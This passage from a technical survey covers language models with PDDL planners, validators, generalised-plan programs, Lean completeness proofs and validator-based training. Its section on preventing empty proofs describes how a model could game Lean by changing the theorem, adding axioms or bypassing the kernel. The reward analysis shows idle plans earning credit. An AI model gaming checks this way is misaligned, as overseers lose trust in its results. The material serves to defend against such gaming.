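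Blocksworld in PDDL was the least affected, with premature solving making up only about 4 per cent of the reasoning. A PDDL problem file has no place for a finished plan, which limits what a model can copy into it. Amonkar and colleagues also replaced the values in the task with placeholders and gave the program the real values only when it ran. This eliminated 97 per cent of the premature solving without reducing accuracy.

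It is therefore better to have the model write the problem and a planner solve it when a trusted domain file exists, the request can be expressed in that file's vocabulary, and a planner can handle tasks of that size. Having the model write the plan and a validator check it makes more sense when the planner runs out of time, or when a correct problem file already exists and a strong model is available.

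The ward can reduce the risk of a misread request by giving the model less to write. If a database records which beds are free and clean, an ordinary program can produce the objects and the initial state, where most of the errors in Saraiva and Kirste's tests occurred, and the model writes only the goal. Another program can show the goal to the nurse in fixed sentences, such as "Ann is in bed B" and "Bed A is clean", and ask her to confirm it before the planner starts. These sentences are easier to check than a plan, though the nurse still has to notice if part of the goal is missing.

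### The objection that the model becomes a translator

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati and colleagues argue that using language models only as translators for planners is too pessimistic, because the models can also supply approximate knowledge and candidate plans. A pipeline that ends in a planner is also limited by what the planner can express and how large a search it can finish. Their generate-and-test loop avoids these limits.

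Saraiva and Kirste take the opposite view, that for work requiring formal guarantees, language models should make planners easier to use rather than replace them. Translation is also more demanding than the objection implies, because the formaliser has to supply facts that a natural description leaves out. This takes the knowledge that Kambhampati and colleagues want models to contribute. The objection is stronger when the domain file doesn't cover part of a request. If the nurse asks for a quiet bed and the ward's file has no predicate for noise, the planner cannot account for her wish, but a language model could still suggest the bed furthest from the door and let her judge whether it is suitable.

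## Writing one program that plans for a whole domain

In the approaches described so far, the language model starts from scratch on every task. A ward that moves fifty patients a day would pay for fifty replies, and each could contain a new mistake. The alternative is to ask the model once for a program that produces plans for any number of tasks in the same domain. People can read and test the program before anyone relies on it, and running it costs almost nothing.

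What an overseer has to check depends on which part of the planning the code takes over.

| What the model writes | What an error can do | What protects the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised plan | Produce an invalid plan or none | Validating each plan |
| Heuristic | Slow the search or make it miss plans | A sound planner |
| Successor function and goal test | Make an invalid plan look valid | Validating each plan against a separate description |

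A generalised plan is a program that outputs a plan for any task in a given class from one domain. A heuristic estimates how far a state is from the goal, so a planner can explore promising states first. A successor function lists the actions possible in a state and the states they lead to, and a goal test checks whether a state satisfies the goal.

### Generalised plans in Python

A generalised plan for the ward could work like this:

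```
for each patient whom the goal puts in a new bed:
    if the new bed is dirty, clean it
    transfer the patient to the new bed
for each bed that the goal requires to be clean:
    if the bed is dirty, clean it
```

For Ann's task, the program produces the usual three actions. It also works for 200 patients moving to 200 free beds. But it fails if Ann and Bob need to swap beds, because neither bed is free and the program never uses a third bed. A validator would reject the plan, but the staff would still lack a working one.

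In *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write such programs in Python for seven domains. They gave it the domain file and two example tasks, then asked for a summary of the domain, a strategy that needs no search, and a function that implements the strategy. A script ran the function on training tasks and reported any Python exception, timeout, badly formatted plan or invalid plan to GPT-4, which had up to four chances to correct the code. For invalid plans, the script passed on VAL's repair advice, which GPT-4 used to repair the program rather than the plan.

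Averaged over ten runs, the programs solved between 60 and 100 per cent of new, larger tasks in five of the domains. They needed debugging to do this well. In Delivery, a domain about distributing newspapers, they solved 90 per cent of the tasks with debugging and 10 per cent without it. In nearly all runs, a program either solved every training task and every test task, or failed on both. Performance on the small training tasks was therefore a good guide to performance on larger tasks of the same kind.

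The programs solved only 10 per cent of the tasks in Spanner and 1 per cent in Miconic, the lift domain. In Spanner, a man walks along a one-way corridor, picks up single-use spanners and tightens nuts with them. GPT-4's strategies often relied on him being able to walk back. Debugging the code seldom helped, because the strategy was wrong.

In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) debug the strategy before the model writes any code. The model writes the strategy as pseudocode and follows it to produce plans for six small tasks, which VAL then checks. If a plan fails, the model must explain which part of the pseudocode caused the error before revising it. In the Logistics domain, this revealed that a strategy never unloaded packages from the truck before loading them onto the aeroplane. The test is indirect,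 since the model can also make a mistake while following a correct strategy.

The model then writes and debugs several versions of the program, and the system keeps the one that solves the most debugging tasks. Across 17 domains, the best set-up, with DeepSeek-V3.2, solved 82 per cent of the test tasks on average. A reimplementation of Silver and colleagues' method with the same model solved 68 per cent, and an established search method solved 95 per cent within the same limit of 45 seconds per task. But the best programs were faster than the search method on 97 per cent of the tasks that both could solve, and their plans were only 1.1 times as long on average. Writing programs for all 17 domains cost about 5.50 dollars, but writing one for Goldminer, the slowest domain, took almost five and a half hours.

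To test whether the models had memorised known solutions, the researchers replaced the names in seven domains with new but meaningful ones. For example, a ferry that carries cars became a squirrel that carries nuts between trees. GPT-4o's programs still solved 76 per cent of the tasks, the same as with the original names. With generic names such as "action_1", they solved 35 per cent. GPT-4o apparently needed meaningful names, though they didn't have to be familiar.

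In 14 domains, at least one of DeepSeek's three runs produced a program that solved every test task. The researchers read these programs and concluded that they would solve every task the domain's task generator could produce. That conclusion does not cover every task the domain file allows. The Ferry programs, for instance, assume that no car starts on the ferry and that the goal does not specify where the ferry ends up. The domain file allows tasks that break either assumption, but the generator never produces them.

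### Programs that choose one action at a time

A program can also be sound by design. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, had models write policies, which are programs that choose the next action in a given state. The surrounding software lists the possible actions and lets the policy choose one. If the policy returns anything else, the software picks a possible action at random. It applies the action, repeats the process and returns a plan only when it reaches the goal. Any plan it returns is therefore valid according to the domain file, however bad the policy is. Because the software makes a validator's checks during planning, the overseer has to trust it as much as a validator.

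The researchers tested the policies on 900 tasks from ten domains, with half an hour for each. The policies solved 563 tasks and the planner LAMA solved 557. The policies solved all 90 tasks in each of six domains, including Blocksworld and Spanner, but none in Floortile or Sokoban. Chen and colleagues also built a system that used small training tasks to decide, for each domain, whether to run the policy alone or combine it with search. This system solved 630 tasks.

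A policy on its own can reach a dead end, wander forever, or waste actions. On several Transport tasks, the policy's plans cost up to 100 times as much as LAMA's, partly because it sometimes chose a random action and then undid it. Such a plan is valid, but in the ward it could mean moving Ann back and forth dozens of times. A limit on plan length is therefore a useful addition to the validity check.

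### Heuristics for a planner

Some domains, such as Sokoban, have no simple strategy that a program could follow, so a planner has to search. A good heuristic can shorten the search considerably.

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked each of several models for 25 heuristics per domain. They tried these on training tasks and kept the one that solved the most. The heuristics guided Pyperplan, a simple planner written in Python for teaching, which always continued from the state with the lowest estimate. In Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1's heuristic adds one for every misplaced block and two for every block on top of it, so a misplaced block under three others adds seven.

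This estimate can be too high without making the plan invalid, because Pyperplan itself determines which actions are possible and when it has reached the goal. The heuristic only affects the order of the search.

With DeepSeek-R1's heuristics, Pyperplan solved 373 of 720 test tasks in eight domains, compared with 243 using FF, a widely used heuristic that works in any domain. Fast Downward, which is written in the much faster language C++, solved 324 with the best of six general heuristics and 371 with heuristics that a statistical method had learned for each domain. In Floortile, however, Pyperplan solved only 4 tasks with the generated heuristics, compared with 10 using FF. All the experiments together cost about seven dollars.

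A bad heuristic can also make a planner incomplete. If the heuristic wrongly returns infinity for a state, meaning that the goal is unreachable from there, the planner may discard a state that every valid plan passes through. Chen and colleagues prevent this by replacing infinity with a large number. Python code running inside a planner can also do more than return an estimate, such as change the planner's record of the current state. An overseer who does not trust the model should isolate its code and still pass the finished plan to a separate validator.

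### Successor functions and goal tests

*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) extends the idea to tasks that are hard to describe in PDDL. It defines the possible actions and the goal in Rust code instead. According to Corrêa and colleagues, people had to translate each domain into Rust by hand.

In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) had language models write a successor function and a goal test for each domain in Python. A standard search algorithm uses these to solve any task in the domain. An expert gave the model feedback until the code was right, and the resulting programs solved every task in the datasets tested.

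In *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues replaced the expert's feedback with automatic tests. They call a successor function sound if every step it returns is possible, and complete if it returns every possible step. A goal test is sound if it rejects every state that is not a goal, and complete if it accepts every goal state. In the Game of 24, the state is the list of numbers still to be combined. A goal test that only looks for a 24 in the list, for example, would wrongly accept [24, 1], even though the player still has to use the 1. One of the automatic tests checks that every step shortens the list by exactly one number.

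On each of the five kinds of problem tested, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, most of the models reached 100 per cent accuracy in at least one of five trials. But code that passes a set of tests may still contain errors, so Cao and colleagues also validated every solution. An effect missing from the successor function causes errors in the search, just as one missing from the domain file causes errors in validation, so only a check against a separate description can find the mistake.

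In their 2026 position paper, Katz and colleagues consider policy code the most promising approach for agents that work with apps and web services. Such code can gather information between actions and convert data from one service's format to another's. They suggest combining it with search to handle the parts of a task that have no simple strategy.

### A proof that covers every valid task

Tests cover only the tasks that someone has tried. Stein, Hodel and colleagues had to read their programs to conclude that the programs would always work, and such reading takes expertise and can go wrong. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, published in September 2026, replaces this reading with a proof that a computer checks. Stein and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol write both the program and the proof in Lean, a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems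 about programs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every proof, much as Isabelle checked the proofs about validators.

Spanner, where GPT-4 had mostly failed, shows what such a proof involves. In one small task, Bob starts in a shed and can walk through two locations to a gate, but cannot walk back. One spanner is at each of those two locations, and two loose nuts are at the gate. The strategy is to pick up every spanner on the way and then tighten each nut with a different one. Here, that takes seven actions: three walks, two pick-ups and two tightenings.

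GPT-5.6-Sol turned the strategy into a 99-line Lean program. At each location, the program picks up all the usable spanners and then looks for a link to the next location. When there is none, it uses one spanner on each nut. Informally, this always works because Bob passes every location, so he arrives with all the usable spanners. There are at least as many spanners as nuts, and each nut takes one spanner, so he cannot run out too early. A formal proof also has to show that every precondition holds at every step, for a corridor of any length.

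### From PDDL to Lean

Before Lean can check anything, a converter must translate the domain file. The converter is an ordinary program with fixed rules, so the language model has no influence on the translation. It numbers the objects and turns each predicate into a function that returns true or false. If the shed is object 7 and the next location is object 5, then `link(7, 5)` is true. The converter keeps facts that no action can change, such as the links, separate from the rest. A goal can require each fact to be true, require it to be false, or leave it open. The Spanner goal requires every nut to be tight but leaves Bob's final location open.

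Each action becomes two functions, one for its preconditions and one for its effects. `ValidPlan` checks that a whole plan is executable, and `runPlan` computes the plan's final state even if it is not. A correct plan must therefore pass `ValidPlan` and end in a state that satisfies the goal.

Stein and colleagues argue mathematically that the translation preserves meaning, so that a plan is valid in Lean exactly when the corresponding plan is valid in PDDL. Lean does not check the converter itself, so an overseer has to trust that too. The converter supports only basic PDDL, without action costs.

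### The theorem and its conditions

If `solve` is the program that GPT-5.6-Sol wrote, the theorem it has to prove is, in slightly simplified notation:

```
for every initial state s and every goal g:
    if   ValidInit(s) and ValidGoal(s, g)
    then ValidPlan(solve(s, g), s)
    and  SatisfiesGoal(runPlan(solve(s, g), s), g)
```

In words, the program returns a valid plan for every task that meets the conditions `ValidInit` and `ValidGoal`. There are infinitely many such tasks, so testing could not establish this.

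A person has to write the two conditions, because PDDL has no way of defining which problem files are sensible. For Spanner, they include the following:

- There are at least as many spanners as nuts.
- The locations form a one-way chain, and no location is reachable from itself.
- All the nuts are loose at the start.
- The goal requires every nut to be tight.

Without such conditions, the theorem would be false. If there were more nuts than spanners, no plan would exist. If the corridor had a fork, the program would follow the first link it found and could miss a spanner on the other branch.

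Stein and colleagues also wrote invariants, which are facts that hold at the start and remain true after every possible action. One example is that every nut is either loose or tight. GPT-5.6-Sol had to prove that each action preserves the invariants before it could use them in the main proof.

### Two ways of writing the proof

The researchers gave the model pseudocode from the earlier study, which they had checked and corrected where necessary, so it did not have to discover the strategies itself. For each of the 13 domains, the model wrote a program that Lean accepted and that solved six small test tasks, with VAL checking the plans. Ten of the programs worked on the first attempt.

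In the basic proof procedure, the model writes the whole proof at once. If Lean reports an error, the model writes the whole proof again, up to six times. This worked for seven domains, including Ferry and Logistics, in two to four attempts. For the other six, GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the proof was too complex to write in one go.

For those six, Stein and colleagues had the model first write a sketch stating all the lemmas (intermediate results) it expected to need, some of which it could leave unproved. A program then added the definitions, lemmas and theorems to the file one at a time, and Lean checked each addition. If one failed, the model repaired only that one. It could also add lemmas missing from the sketch. The proof counted only when every lemma was proved.

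This procedure succeeded in Blocksworld, Goldminer, Miconic, Rovers and Spanner. The Spanner proof took 36 exchanges with the model.

### Preventing empty proofs

Language models sometimes find ways to make Lean accept a file that does not prove the intended result. Stein and colleagues identify three ways this could happen:

- **Changing the theorem.** The model could add an assumption that makes the theorem easy, or redefine a symbol so that the same text means something else.
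- **Assuming the result.** The proof could rely on an extra axiom, which is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The axiom would not appear in the theorem's wording.
- **Avoiding the kernel.** The model could use Lean's facilities for code that writes code, or exploit a bug in the way Lean processes a file piece by piece, so that the kernel never checks the proof.

They use four checks. To protect the theorem, their software rejects custom notation and other code that changes how Lean reads later lines, and it confirms that the finished file contains the theorem exactly as they wrote it. It also checks that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Finally, it rebuilds the whole file from scratch and runs Lean's standalone checker on it, since the piece-by-piece checking during debugging might have missed something.

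These checks are necessary because the model receives an error message after every failed attempt, so an acceptance test with a loophole would reward it for finding the loophole. A faulty critic can do the same in a generate-and-test loop.

### Twelve of thirteen domains

GPT-5.6-Sol produced a program with an accepted proof for 12 of the 13 domains. Writing the program and proof took between 9 minutes for Heavy, a domain about stacking items by weight, and 54 minutes for Rovers. Most of this time went into the proof. Earlier automatic methods had produced such proofs only for simple cases, such as Logistics with a single vehicle. The success on Rovers is notable because no model in the earlier study had written a program that solved all the test tasks in that domain.

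The exception was Transport, where the model could not prove that the program was complete. The program may well be complete, since it solved all the easy and medium test tasks from the 2023 planning competition.

The researchers chose the 13 domains from the 17 in the earlier study. They left out Gripper because it resembles another domain, Beluga because language models had struggled to write programs for it, and Minigrid and Visitall because it is hard to specify which of their tasks have a solution. The success rate therefore applies to domains with a known strategy and a clear description of the valid tasks, and many real domains lack both.

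### What the proof adds and what people still have to write

The ward's staff can use VAL to check a plan only after a program has produced it. If VAL rejects the plan, the staff have to find another way to move the patient. With a completeness proof, they know in advance that the program will return a valid plan for every task that meets the proof's conditions. The proof does not limit the plan's length or the program's running time, so a complete program could still be slow and produce needlessly long plans.

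People still have to write the domain file and get the conditions right, and any errors in the domain file carry over to the proof. If the conditions are loose enough to admit a task without a solution, the theorem is false. The model's attempts to prove it will then fail, as they did for Transport, and the reason may not be obvious. Conditions that are too strict are more dangerous, because Lean accepts a proof that covers fewer tasks than its users think. If the conditions contradict each other, no task meets them, and the theorem is true of any program. The four checks would not detect this, since they are designed to detect cheating by the model, not mistakes by the person who wrote the conditions. A simple precaution is to confirm that a varied set of real tasks meets the conditions.

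Someone also has to check that each new task meets the proof's assumptions. A proof for the ward's program would assume, among other things, that every patient's new bed is free at the start. If a nurse asked for Ann and Bob to swap beds, the proof would not apply and the program would return an invalid plan. Running VAL on every plan would catch this, along with errors in the converter.

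## Training language models with a validator's verdicts

Training changes the numerical weights that determine a language model's output, which a generate-and-test loop leaves unchanged. Developers can use a validator during training to filter the example plans a model learns from, reward whole plans that the model writes, or label single steps as good or bad. Trained models write valid plans far more often in the domains they were trained on, but small models mostly fail in new domains.

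### Learning from checked plans

The simplest method is imitation, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning. It needs many correct plans, and programs can produce them without human help:

1. A generator writes thousands of problem files for a domain.
2. A planner solves them.
3. A validator checks the plans, and the program discards those that fail.
4. The language model trains on the remaining pairs of problem and plan, learning to predict each plan piece by piece.

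In an early example, *Plansformer* (Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues, 2022) started from CodeT5, a small language model for computer code, and trained a separate copy for each of four domains. Each copy learned from 14,400 problems paired with plans from Fast Downward. The paper used VAL only to test the results. Before this training, 0.6 per cent of CodeT5's plans were valid. Afterwards, 90 per cent were valid in Blocksworld, 85 per cent in Towers of Hanoi, 83 per cent in Grippers and 77 per cent in Driverlog, where drivers deliver packages by truck. The tasks were small, with no more than five blocks or disks.

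None of the copies could write a valid plan for another copy's domain. After training on 2,000 further examples from a new domain, the Blocksworld copy wrote about half as many valid plans in that domain as the copy that had specialised in it. After 14,400 further examples, 97 per cent of its Towers of Hanoi plans were valid, and it beat the specialist. Practice in one domain therefore made the next one easier to learn, but the copy still needed examples from the new domain.

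Filtering training examples with a validator matters more when a language model writes them, since many will be wrong, than when a sound planner does, since few will need removing. Even with filtering, training a model to imitate examples penalizes any departure from them, including when the model's own plan is valid.

### Checking each step the model writes

*Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025) presents PDDL-Instruct, which trains a model to work out why each action is possible. In the first phase, the model studies correct plans and deliberately faulty ones, with explanations of which preconditions hold and what goes wrong. In the second phase, it writes its own plans as a chain of states and actions. For Ann's task in the hospital ward, it would list the three initial facts, then `(clean bed-b)`, then the four facts that hold afterwards.

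VAL checks every transition. Training first adjusts the model's weights to improve individual transitions, then adjusts them again to improve complete plans. This cycle repeats up to 10 or 15 times. The model gets no feedback in the final test.

The table shows how many of the 100 test tasks in each domain Llama 3 8B solved. The last two columns give results for up to 15 cycles.

| Domain | Before training | First phase only | Both phases, yes-or-no verdicts | Both phases, detailed errors |
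|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 78 | 89 | 94 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 1 | 32 | 49 | 64 |
| Logistics | 11 | 23 | 72 | 79 |

GPT-4 reached 91, 59 and 78 with detailed errors. The Llama results are easier to build on because anyone can retrain that model, whereas Verma and colleagues had only limited access to GPT-4. Detailed errors led to better results than yes-or-no verdicts in every comparison, though with 100 tasks the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The gap was widest in Mystery Blocksworld, where VAL's reports had helped GPT-4 little when they were only included in its prompt.

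The method covers only basic PDDL, without durations, action costs or conditional effects, and it accepts any valid plan, however long. More than a third of the plans for Mystery Blocksworld still failed. The reported scores don't separate domains the model was trained on from new ones, so they are weak evidence that it learned to plan in general.

### Familiar and unseen domains

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*. They fine-tuned a Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on 40,000 examples, 4,000 from each of ten competition domains, with a fifth of the examples set aside for validation. A planner called Probe wrote the plans and VAL checked them. The test had 100 new tasks from each of the ten domains and 250 from each of two domains not used in fine-tuning, Rover and Briefcase.

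After three passes through the examples, 82.9 per cent of the plans in familiar domains were valid. In the two unseen domains, none were.

The researchers then trained three variants. The first used arbitrary symbols, chosen anew for each task, in place of all names. The second used plans without brackets or time stamps. The third used the same compact format, but after one pass of imitation it was trained with rewards based on VAL's verdicts. The table gives the percentage of valid plans, with the five domains where the results differed most.

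| Domain | Imitation | Arbitrary names | Compact format | VAL reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90 | 100 | 4 | 92 |
| Maintenance | 98 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Floortile | 100 | 93 | 73 | 80 |
| Satellite | 16 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
| Parking | 56 | 45 | 62 | 14 |
| Average of all ten | 82.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 78.1 |
| Rover and Briefcase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of each drop in the averages comes from a single domain, which weakens Belcamino and colleagues' conclusion that the model depended on names and formatting. Without Maintenance, arbitrary names lowered the average by only about two points. Each variant also had only one training run, and the ordinary model's Blocksworld score went from 96 to 50 to 90 over its three passes. The drop to 4 per cent may therefore be partly due to when training stopped. The zeros in the unseen domains are more convincing, because all four versions failed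 on all 500 tasks.

The failed plans there had correct syntax and seldom broke a precondition, but they went in circles or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model had learned something about which actions are possible, but not how to choose among them in a new domain.

### Rewarding whole plans

Reinforcement learning lets a model try its own plans and strengthens whatever earns a high reward, so no example plan is needed. In the version that Belcamino and colleagues used, called GRPO, one round works as follows:

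1. The model writes several plans for the same task, in this case three.
2. VAL checks each plan, and a program turns the verdict into a number.
3. The program compares each plan's reward with the others in the group.
4. Training makes the better plans more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Reward training raised the model's share of valid plans from 51.9 to 80.1 per cent in half a pass through the tasks. A pass took about five times as long as with imitation, so reward training saved no time overall, but it does not require a planner to produce example plans.

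The reward was +1 for a valid plan, +0.1 for an executable plan that misses the goal, −0.1 for a plan with an unmet precondition, and 0 for a syntax error or any other failure. Applied to Ann's task, the rule gives these rewards:

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Clean B, transfer Ann, clean A | +1 |
| Clean B, transfer Ann | +0.1 |
| Clean B, again and again | +0.1 |
| An empty plan, if VAL accepts it as a plan | +0.1 |
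| Gibberish | 0 |
| Transfer Ann, clean B, clean A | −0.1 |

The last plan has the right three actions with only the first two in the wrong order, yet it scores lower than gibberish. A plan that cleans the same bed forever scores the same as one that lacks only the final step.

Suppose a serious attempt succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise breaks a precondition. Its average reward is *p* − 0.1(1 − *p*), or 1.1*p* − 0.1. Repeated cleaning earns 0.1 every time, so a serious attempt has a higher average reward only if *p* is above about 18 per cent. It has a higher average reward than gibberish only if *p* is above 9 per cent. The rule therefore discourages serious attempts at the tasks where a model is least likely to succeed.

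The small size of these rewards offers less protection than it seems to, because GRPO in its usual form divides the differences in reward within a group by their standard deviation. If one plan in a group of three earns +0.1 and the others earn −0.1, the better plan is reinforced as strongly as a valid plan would be in its place.

The paper describes no guard against idle plans, such as a minimum length or a test for progress, but two features of the experiment limit the harm. About half of the model's plans were already valid when training with rewards began, so real attempts to solve a problem usually earned a reward. The published scores also count only valid plans, so idle ones could not inflate them.

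An average can hide a domain where serious attempts earned no more reward than idle plans. In Parking, the rewarded model reached only 14 per cent, against 62 per cent for imitation in the same format. The model may have learned to write idle plans, or it may have had too little practice before the rewards began. Counting how many of the failed plans were executable would help distinguish these explanations. The reward cannot be the main cause of the wandering in Rover and Briefcase, even though it looks like behaviour that earns +0.1, because the versions trained without the reward wandered too.

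Giving every failed plan zero would remove the wrong incentives, but a model that never produces a valid plan would then learn nothing. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, instead gave invalid plans partial credit for matching a planner's plan. The score was the length of the longest unbroken run of actions the two plans shared, divided by the length of the planner's plan. Under this rule, an empty plan earns nothing, and a plan that keeps cleaning endlessly earns credit only for its one matching action. However, a nearly valid plan also earns little if it takes a different route from the planner's.

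They had first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on eight domains, where it solved 99.3 per cent of tasks like those in training and 34.8 per cent of longer ones, but it solved none in two new domains. Reward training on a tenth of the longer tasks raised the score on the rest to 41.5 per cent, while imitation on the same tasks raised it to 37.7 per cent. Reward training also raised the score in the new domains from 0 to 12.5 per cent. This is the only evidence in either study that reward training helps in new domains, and it is fragile, because a version of the model that had also learned to mark its own mistakes stayed at zero.

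Any training reward also passes on errors in the domain file. If the ward's file omits the line that makes a vacated bed dirty, the plan without the final cleaning earns +1 every time, and the model learns to leave beds dirty. The risk grows when a language model writes the domain. In *Self-CriTeach*, a framework for robot planning, domains written this way supply both the example plans and the rewards. A bug in the validator would have the same effect, so the overseer should check a trained model's plans with a validator that wasn't used in training.

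### Labelling single steps

A reward for a whole plan does not identify the action that made it fail. A process reward model is a language model that identifies faulty steps in reasoning generally by scoring each step of a solution. Training one usually requires people or other language models to judge many steps, which is expensive and error-prone. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, generated the step labels from planning tasks instead.

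Their program starts in a task's initial state and samples several random actions, some possible and some not. It labels each one, turns it into an English sentence and stores it. Then it takes the best action, moves to the next state and repeats the process until it reaches the goal. The labels have five levels:

| Kind of action | Score |
|---|---|
| Impossible in this state | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
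| Forces the best plan to return to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Possible, but not part of any shortest plan | 0.75 |
| Part of a shortest plan | 1 |

This scale avoids the faults of the whole-plan reward because an impossible action never scores above a possible one and idle moves score below useful ones. But a validator's check of preconditions can identify only the impossible actions. The other labels require a planner that finds shortest plans, so the method works only for tasks small enough to solve that way. The program produced nearly a million labelled steps from 14,714 tasks in 11 domains. The shortest plans for these tasks averaged about eight actions.

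*Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) uses failed steps to teach a model when to turn back. Its system, Pyligent, first trains a model on correct solutions, then has it continue from various points in them. A validator checks these continuations. When one fails, Pyligent finds the last step before it went wrong and creates a training example of returning to that step, with the reason for the failure. Later versions of the model explore again and produce new examples.

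After training on correct solutions alone, Qwen 3 4B solved 29.4 per cent of 2,740 Blocksworld test tasks, compared with 50.4 per cent with Pyligent. The paper's abstract gives a gain of only 13 points, which does not match its results table. Turning back explains only a small part of the gain, since it helped with little more than 11 per cent of the nearly 700 tasks that only Pyligent solved. The additional practice probably mattered more. In a maze-like task where dead ends appear only after several moves, the gain was far larger, from 3.8 to 76.5 per cent.

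### Effects outside planning

Pisano and Navigli found that their labels helped models judge reasoning in other subjects. They trained reward models on PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, two existing collections of mathematical solutions, with and without the planning data. They then tested whether the models could find the first error in a solution or recognise that it had none. The table shows scores out of 100 before and after adding the planning data. The middle column covers subjects such as biology, medicine and logic, and the last column covers a planning domain excluded from training.

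| Model and existing data | Mathematics | Other subjects | New planning domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, PRM800K | 60.6 → 62.9 | 27.6 → 33.5 | 25.7 → 80.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PRM800K | 46.9 → 49.3 | 25.9 → 35.7 | 63.7 → 79.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, Math-Shepherd | 30.4 → 44.0 | 4.6 → 18.4 | 0 → 89.6 |

These gains are the best evidence that training on data from a formal model of planning can improve performance on other tasks. But adding the planning data doubled the training data, so part of the improvement may come from quantity alone. A model trained only on planning data did worse on most tests than models trained on ordinary reasoning data. The tests measure how well a model finds errors in a given solution, not how well it solves the problem itself.

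In *ProtoReasoning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) did test problem solving, using a much larger model with 150 billion parameters. They added planning tasks in PDDL and logic puzzles in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, to 100,000 ordinary training examples. Depending on the PDDL task, the model had to write a plan, fill gaps in one, or put shuffled actions in order. DeepSeek-R1 supplied worked reasoning for the first round of training. The researchers then had their own model try each task ten times, used VAL to check the plans, and dropped tasks the model always or never solved. After a last round of filtering, 2,424 PDDL tasks and 4,196 Prolog puzzles remained.

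The model's score rose from 46.7 to 53.0 per cent on planning tasks written in ordinary language and from 53.1 to 59.5 on choosing and calling software functions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, it rose from 82.7 to 86.7. The rise from 72 to 73 per cent on a mathematics competition with 30 problems is too small to mean much.

He and colleagues tested only Prolog separately, so it is unknown how much of the overall gain came from PDDL. In the Prolog test, most of the benefit disappeared when they removed the worked reasoning from the examples. Some of the overall gain may therefore come from imitating DeepSeek-R1 rather than from the formal tasks.

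The other training studies offer no evidence on this question. PDDL-Instruct and the small-model experiments tested only planning, and Beresnev and colleagues tested their models on the same kinds of task used in training.

### Why small models fail where frontier models succeed

The small models' failures in Rover and Briefcase are only partly comparable with the success of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved nearly two thirds of a set of new competition tasks even when the names in them were meaningless. The small models' fine-tuning left out Rover and Briefcase entirely, whereas the frontier models were tested on new tasks from published domains that may well have been in their general training data.

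Size is one possible explanation. Belcamino and colleagues also suggest that ten domains are too few for a model to learn what planning tasks have in common. A model trained on so few domains may also lose some of its general ability. Frontier models have much broader training, but their developers do not publish enough about it to show how much planning it includes.

Frontier models also reason at length before answering, whereas Belcamino and colleagues trained theirs to write the plan straight away. Writing out preconditions and effects is not enough, however. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn trained their model to do this with the sentences of each task description shuffled. All of its plans in new domains became executable, but none reached the goal. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give models of several sizes the same training, vary the number of domains, and test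 all the models on newly invented domains.

The small-model results therefore show a risk of narrow fine-tuning rather than a limit on language models in general. For example, a small model trained only on planning for a hospital ward can't be relied on to plan for the operating theatre.

### Valid plans and valid reasoning

VAL checks a reasoning model's plan but not the reasoning text before it, so a valid plan does not show that the reasoning was correct. Kambhampati's group studied the connection between reasoning and result in mazes, where a program can check both. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained models on 500,000 mazes, each with a correct record, or trace, of how A*, a standard search algorithm, finds the path. The models learned to write such a trace before giving their own path.

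A trace is valid if it follows the rules of A*, and a plan is valid if it leads through the maze. Valid traces and valid plans often went together, but some models wrote a valid trace and then a wrong plan, and others wrote an invalid trace and then a correct plan, even though every trace in the training data was correct. A valid plan therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning was valid. Mazes are a narrow test, and the mismatch could be rarer or more common in a general-purpose model.

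Verma and colleagues argue that PDDL-Instruct is robust against such mismatches because VAL checks each step of the reasoning. These checks can show that the stated steps are correct, but not that the model relied on them to choose its plan. In their final test, VAL checks only the plans. A reward for valid plans gives even less assurance, since a valid plan receives +1 whether the text before it is sound, muddled or false.

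In the ward example, a model might write that bed B needs cleaning because its last patient had an infection, and then produce the usual valid plan for Ann. VAL would confirm that the plan works in the domain model but would not check whether the patient had an infection, so a nurse who acted on that remark would be relying on a claim that had not been checked.

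## Building a formal model where none exists

Most of the checks described so far relied on a trusted domain file, which many workplaces don't have. A language model can draft one from a description of the work, and a planner can use the draft to find plans. But a validator that uses this draft shows only that a plan is consistent with the language model's own account of the world.

Suppose a language model drafts the domain file for the hospital ward and leaves out `(not (is-clean ?from))`, the effect that marks a vacated bed as dirty. A planner can then drop the last step of Ann's plan. The table shows what the two remaining actions do in the draft and on the real ward.

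| Point in the plan | True in the draft | True on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Ann in A, A clean, B free | Ann in A, A clean, B free |
| After cleaning B | Ann in A, A clean, B free, B clean | Ann in A, A clean, B free, B clean |
| After the transfer | Ann in B, B clean, A free, A clean | Ann in B, B clean, A free |

VAL accepts this plan, and so would a validator with a machine-checked proof, but the next patient gets a dirty bed.

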